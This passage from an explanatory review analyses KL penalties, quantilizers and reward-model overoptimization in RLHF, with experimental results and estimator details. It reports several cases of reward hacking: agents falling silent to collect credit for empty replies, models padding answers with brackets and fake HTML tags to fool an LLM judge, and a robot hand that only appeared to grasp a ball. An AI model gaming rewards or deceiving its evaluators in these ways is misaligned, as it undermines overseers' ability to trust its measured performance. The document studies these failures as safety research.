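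GPT-3.5-turbo compared the teachers' transcripts and chose the untrained reference model's over the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the episodes without raising the budget, the 20-nat agents were silent even more often, although their average divergence per token was lower.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, an always-silent policy would be more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training text. They conclude that the 10-nat agent was probably further from that process than from the model of it. The inference is rough because the 10-nat agent was not always silent and nobody measured how common such conversations are.

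The experiment supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator toward simple behavior while incurring only a small KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether high-reward policies are usually simple. The agent's strategy also depended on a reward that gave half credit for an empty reply. Giving empty replies no credit would have removed this exploit, though perhaps not others.

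### When the imitator is too confident

An imitator can also fail by ruling out too much. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network trained to copy an expert. For each situation, the network predicted a normal distribution over actions. The variance was small near the expert's recordings, as it should be, but even smaller in situations the expert had never visited.

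If the agent's average action differs from the reference's by d, and the reference has standard deviation σ₀, the difference adds d²/(2σ₀²) to the KL divergence. With d = 1, this is 2 nats at σ₀ = 0.5 and 5,000 nats at σ₀ = 0.01. If σ₀ shrinks away from the reference's data, the penalty pulls the agent hardest toward the reference where the reference is least reliable. Rudner and colleagues show that this makes training slow and unstable. Setting a minimum variance stops the divergence from exploding but still pulls the agent toward poor predictions. They instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, and their agents outperformed the leading methods on several walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

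This remedy works because the reward in those tasks is correct. Where the reference is uncertain, the KL penalty gives the agent more freedom to follow the reward. If the reward is a flawed proxy, the same freedom lets the agent exploit the proxy's errors in unfamiliar situations, the danger Cohen and colleagues describe. Accurate uncertainty estimates therefore aren't enough to make an imitator a safe reference.

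Their solution is an imitator that asks for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 it asks a human for help. As long as the set contains the true demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any policy's divergence from the demonstrator is then no larger than its divergence from the imitator, which an ordinary imitator does not guarantee.

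Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic task. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, though they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible. The guarantee is also strongest for actions the demonstrator would never take, because a policy under a KL limit can still take rare actions much more often.

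### Repeated choices

The silent teacher incurred a large penalty early and little afterwards, a pattern that analyzing a single choice would not reveal. KL divergences add over a sequence of choices, while caps on the probability ratio multiply. Ten choices by a 0.1-quantilizer can therefore make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the prior.

This matters when actions are harmless one at a time but harmful together. Adapting MIRI's stock-market example, suppose human traders independently place an aggressive sell order one time in ten. One such order does no damage, but ten in a row crash the market. If the proxy always ranks aggressive orders highest, a trading program that quantilizes at every step is certain to crash the market. The table shows the maximum probability of a crash under different limits.

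| Limit | Highest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Human traders, no optimization | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ratio of 10 over the whole sequence | 1 in 1 billion |
| KL of 2.3 nats over the whole sequence | 12% |
| Ratio of 10, or KL of 2.3 nats, at each step | 100% |

If each order instead did separate damage, and earlier orders didn't affect later ones, quantilizing at every step would be much safer. The expected damage would be at most ten times the traders', both at each step and in total. The ten-billion figure applies only to harms that depend on the whole sequence.

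A limit on the whole sequence avoids the multiplication but is harder to use. A chatbot can write ten complete answers and send only the best one, but a trading program can't try ten sequences in the real market and keep one, so it needs a simulator or a good estimate of each strategy's results. The program should rank whole strategies by their expected score, because ranking finished attempts would also reward those that scored well only because the market happened to rise. Linear programming can find the best policy under a ratio cap on how often it visits each state if the environment is small and its rules are fully known, but realistic tasks have far too many states for this. *Quantilization*, a reference page on an AI forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

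Limits on total KL also treat useful and dangerous changes alike. Shifting a choice from 50–50 to 60–40 adds about 0.02 nats. Making that small improvement in 1,000 separate decisions adds about 20 nats, the same amount that let the teacher fall silent. A long-running agent with a strict total limit could therefore improve very little at each step, yet still be able to make one drastic change.

### Evidence from deployment

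These arguments apply most strongly to references that nobody has tried out. Years of use give us evidence about how safe a system is. Suppose a system has handled a million requests, and careful audits have found no serious harm. If the requests were independent draws from the same conditions, then with 95% confidence the rate of serious harm is below 3 in a million.

How tightly this bounds a new policy's rate of harm depends on how far the policy can move from the old one. A 0.1-quantilizer would cause harm in at most 30 of every million requests. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy at λ = 5 makes no response more than 148 times likelier, so it would cause harm in at most about 0.04% of requests. The developer could raise λ to about 8 and still keep the rate below 1%. But if the developer knows only that the new policy is within 2.3 nats of the old one, the rate could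 be as high as 22%. Guaranteeing a rate below 1% from that limit alone would require the old system's rate to be below about 10⁻¹⁰², which no feasible amount of testing could show.

The record covers only harms that the auditors could recognize, in conditions like those of the past. If the system previously only answered customers' questions but can now issue refunds, the million requests provide no evidence about fraudulent refunds. The developer could limit the system to its old permissions, or have a person approve any action the record doesn't cover.

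Under familiar conditions, a developer can also build trust in stages. After a modest tilt, the developer can deploy the new policy with the same audits. If another million requests passed without serious harm, the upper limit on the policy's rate of such harm would fall from 30 in a million back to 3. The developer could then make this policy the new reference, since the evidence for its safety would come from the audits and not from the proxy's scores.

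## Whether the penalty raises true reward in experiments

Testing whether a KL penalty raises true reward requires many measurements of true reward, and human judgments are expensive. Most researchers therefore use a large reward model in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established this approach.

### Gold and proxy reward models

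Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and they treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher score, and trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

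One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, a small proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it gave its highest score to a sentence about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell to −0.34. The gold score moves erratically on a single prompt, but its average over many prompts rose smoothly and then declined.

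Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and measure gold scores from that model's average. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: d·(c₁ − c₂·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(c₁ − c₂·log d)

where the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the method and the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the gold scores up to n = 60,000. Under this formula, the whole gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula it disappears at about 7.4 times.

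*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. A parabola in d fitted about as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

The early rise resembles the upper bound of σ√(2KL) on the gain in reward, but that bound never falls as KL grows. Mroueh's tighter bound rises and then falls, and it has exactly the best-of-n form when its two divergences are equal. Both are only upper bounds, and Mroueh's also depends on an assumption about the proxy's errors, so neither can be used to predict where a particular proxy will fail.

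Gao and colleagues point out that if the true reward and the proxy's error were independent and normal, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, so the decline suggests that they are not. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. Training the proxy on more comparisons gave better gold scores, as expected if part of the error is statistical. Larger proxies trained on the same number of comparisons also did better, so the amount of data was not the only limit.

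### A penalty or an early stop

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, as the Donsker–Varadhan formula predicts, but its gold score at that divergence didn't measurably improve. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run early, which supports the view that the penalty only reduces optimization.

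This may be because repeated tilts add up. If each step of unpenalized training tilts the policy slightly toward the proxy reward, the run passes through the same Gibbs policies that penalized runs converge to, and a developer could reach any of them by stopping at the right step.

Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent versions, so the runs without a KL penalty were still somewhat constrained.

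More recent experiments show that KL divergence alone doesn't determine gold reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They compared a penalty toward a fixed reference with one whose reference they periodically reset to the current policy. Although resets in theory only weaken the penalty, they raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. No weight on the fixed-reference penalty matched this result. Resets also improved two of the other three models by 8 to 16 points, and the third did about equally well with and without them.

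This result also complicates the case against resetting the reference. That case concerned the exact optimum, and these runs may have stopped well short of it. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to the path training took. Late in each round, their runs settled in flat regions, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly change its reward, and the proxy was more accurate there.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. This may be partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes also increase the divergence.

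### How far to optimize with a given amount of data

If statistical error were the main problem, a developer with more preference data could safely optimize harder. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n had the highest gold score. The gain at that peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root did almost as well as √(log M). The pattern was the same with exponential tilting and with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones.

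They also prove that no policy within K nats of the reference can gain more than

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from M arises because, in their model, a comparison carries no information about responses outside it. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that part of the ceiling by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow in proportion to log(pM). This is a statistical reason to limit departure from the reference. The limit loosens with more data, as in the PAC-Bayes argument, but much more slowly. If proxy scores are normal, their rule would raise λ by about 37% for that 500-fold increase in data. The PAC-Bayes λ grows as the square root of the number of tests, so it would rise about 22-fold.

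The theorem explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In its proof, the proxy reward of a response is the average true reward given the comparisons, so the policy's proxy and true rewards are equal on average. Extra divergence then has no benefit but does no harm. The experiment also located each peak with the gold model, which a developer wouldn't have.

### What a gold model leaves out

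The gold model is an imperfect model of human preferences. If it and the proxy both overrate confident wrong answers, those answers will count as an improvement in the experiment. Gao and colleagues mention that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings.

Gao and colleagues also leave out the gap between what people choose and what they want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to fool the people judging it by only appearing to grasp a ball. A gold model trained on such judgments would reward the same trick. The policies were also not capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating to systems that are.

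Tasks with checkable answers avoid some of these problems, because a researcher can train on a flawed score and still measure true accuracy.

### The same task with a good and a bad reward

Ackermann and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on grade-school math problems. In one version, a rule checked the answer and its format. In the other, a small language model was given the right answer and graded correctness from 1 to 5. They also trained models to follow instructions, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. The table gives accuracy for math and win rates for instruction following.

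| Task and reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Math, rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Math, model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Math, model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
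| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

Without a penalty, models trained against the judge learned to exploit it by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The larger model became far less accurate than it was before training, but it improved by 18 points when trained with a KL penalty. For the smaller model, the penalty's advantage was within the variation between runs.

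When a rule checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about 8 points and barely changed the larger model's. If the penalty worked mainly by preventing overfitting to the training questions, it should have helped with both rewards, because the questions were the same. It helped only with the reward that could be exploited, which favors the robustness explanation.

The instruction results are also evidence that a penalty can provide a benefit that early stopping doesn't. Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early, based on its win rate in training, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 points. But the preferences and the evaluations both came from GPT-4.1 Nano, so these figures share a weakness of gold-model designs.

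Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty in every row. It penalizes the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the model toward flat regions, but does not limit distance from the reference. The KL penalty may therefore be a rough substitute for avoiding places where the proxy is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make matters worse if a proxy had a flat region of high but mistaken scores.

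*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports a similar result from changing the reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the penalized policy did much better than the unpenalized one. With a reward model trained to avoid overestimates, the penalty was unnecessary, and policies far from the reference performed well. This would be expected under the robustness argument, because a large divergence is dangerous only if the proxy overrates the responses that the policy moves toward.

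Image generators show the same trade-off. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) penalizes departure from the initial model to reduce reward hacking, but notes that a strong penalty slows learning. It therefore applies a light penalty to low-scoring images and a heavy one to high-scoring images, where reward hacking is more likely.

### Dropping the penalty when a rule checks the answer

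Many developers of reasoning models now train without a KL penalty. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, argues that restricting the model's distance from its starting point is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from it. Separately, it says that it scores answers with a rule rather than a reward model because reward models are prone to reward hacking.

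Small experiments support omitting the penalty. *AGPO* (2026) compared three penalty weights on a 7-billion-parameter math model. Single-attempt accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition was 30.1% with no penalty, 29.2% at β = 0.0005 and 28.5% at β = 0.001. The other four test sets had the same ordering, although the differences were small. However, very long training without the penalty led to a noticeable decline. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a large open model, says that the best penalty strength varies by domain and a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics.

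In the robustness argument, a reliable rule makes e close to zero, so there is little to protect against and the penalty only lowers reward. These recipes are therefore weak evidence against using a penalty with a learned reward model, but they do count against treating the penalty as a general requirement.

The penalty can also preserve variety when rewards are only 0 or 1. Many policies then earn a perfect score, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a shrinking penalty leads to one of them, the base model restricted to its correct answers. *AGPO* found little sign of this benefit. The chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct hardly changed across the penalty weights it tested.

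Rule-based checkers can also accept wrong answers, a case Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) consider in *Wrong the Same Way*. Because the Gibbs policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, the ratio of right to wrong answers among them is the same as in the base model. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time and gives a wrong but accepted answer 5% of the time. The share of accepted answers that are right then stays at 30/35, or about 86%, however weak the penalty is. The penalty therefore doesn't protect against these errors, and optimizing harder doesn't increase their share of accepted answers.

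Actual training can depart from this optimum in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a tiny neural network on 64 multiplication questions without a KL penalty. At the start, about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one question, training reduced this share to 2.5%, because penalties for the same answer on other questions also made the network less likely to give it on that one. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every question, the share ended at 16%, within error of its starting value. With a learning rate three times higher, it rose by 60 percentage points. Whether dropping the penalty increases hacking therefore depends on the training method and on how the checker's mistakes are distributed, and the formula for the Gibbs policy includes neither.

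### Penalties that stabilize training

Some developers keep a penalty because training fails without it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and that a weight as small as 0.0001 prevented it. At that weight, always choosing a response that the reference model gives once in a million times would reduce the objective by only 0.0014. A penalty this small can't do much to keep the policy from a rewarding exploit, so its benefit probably comes from steadier updates.

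The reference may not be a trusted model. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard training method collapsed without a KL term when rewards were rare. It was stable with a KL penalty for departing from the policy that had generated the latest batch of data. Because this reference is updated during training, the penalty can't limit how far the policy eventually moves from its starting point.

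In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in asynchronous training, where a model learns from responses its older versions wrote. A penalty weight of 0.005 stabilized otherwise unstable runs. When the data were up to date and the checker was exact, smaller weights gave higher accuracy.

### The penalty that developers compute

A developer can't add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so training programs estimate it from samples. Shah and colleagues studied two common estimators. With w = ρ/π for a sampled token, they are

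K1 = log w

K3 = 1/w − 1 + log w

Both estimates average to the KL divergence under ρ, because 1/w averages one. Training uses the gradient of the divergence, which has two parts because changing the policy changes both the log ratio of each sample and its probability. If a developer adds the estimate directly to the training loss, the program usually computes only the first part. For K1 that part averages zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. Subtracting K1 from the reward instead gives the correct gradient.

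Putting K3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π‖ρ), the divergence with its arguments reversed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, made this use of K3 popular.

The reversal matters because KL(π‖ρ) mainly penalizes dropping actions the reference takes, and hardly penalizes making a rare action common. For a single choice, the optimal density ratio under this penalty is β/(ν − r̂(a)), where ν is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-action example with β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy takes the exploit 5% of the time. The optimal policy under the reversed penalty takes it about 89% of the time and earns a true reward of about 0.065. A penalty about eight times heavier would bring the exploit back down to 5%, but true reward would then be 0.54, hardly above the prior's 0.53. A real run might never find so rare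 an action, but the guarantees for KL(ρ‖π) do not cover a policy trained with the reversed penalty.

Shah and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this weakness, because their checker made no errors. They did find that stability and accuracy depended heavily on how the penalty was applied. Adding K1 to the loss made several runs unstable, and subtracting K3 from the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every weight they tried. K3 in the loss was stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, one 7-billion-parameter model trained with K1 in the reward scored about 6% higher in relative terms on math tests than with K3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science tests outside its training domain. A disappointing result with a KL penalty may therefore reflect a faulty implementation rather than a problem with the objective.

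*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a correction that keeps K3 in the loss but multiplies each estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model generated it. This restores the missing part of the gradient, so the penalty again acts in the intended direction for each token.

The clipping that Tang and colleagues analyze can also undermine the penalty. In the three-action example at λ = 20, clipping the log ratio at 5 hardly affects the Gibbs policy's objective, but it changes which policy is best. The penalty on any one response can no longer exceed 0.25, however much more likely the policy makes it. A policy that takes the exploit about 90% of the time and the excellent action otherwise then has a clipped objective of about 0.755, compared with 0.69 for the Gibbs policy. A developer who clips the ratio should therefore check how often the limit applies during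 training.

### Measured divergences and the theoretical bounds

The penalties that worked in these experiments allowed far too much divergence for the general guarantees to be useful. If a proxy's overestimates lie in a range of width 1, their average can exceed their average under the reference by at most √(KL/2). At 2 nats this limit is already 1, which is too loose to guarantee anything for rewards between 0 and 1.

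In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n sampling reached a KL divergence of about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000, where the bound's margins are 1.7 and 2.2. Their reinforcement learning runs reached much larger divergences. At tens of nats, any proxy score could be entirely error without violating the bound.

The guarantee could become useful again if more were known about the errors. If they were sub-Gaussian with parameter 0.1, the margin would be 0.45 at 10 nats and would reach 1 only at 50 nats. For best-of-n, the ratio cap gives another bound, but at n = 1,000 it limits the overestimate to 0.1 only if the average overestimate under the reference is below 0.0001. None of these experiments established either condition for its proxy, so the bounds do not explain the gains from a penalty, which remain an empirical finding.
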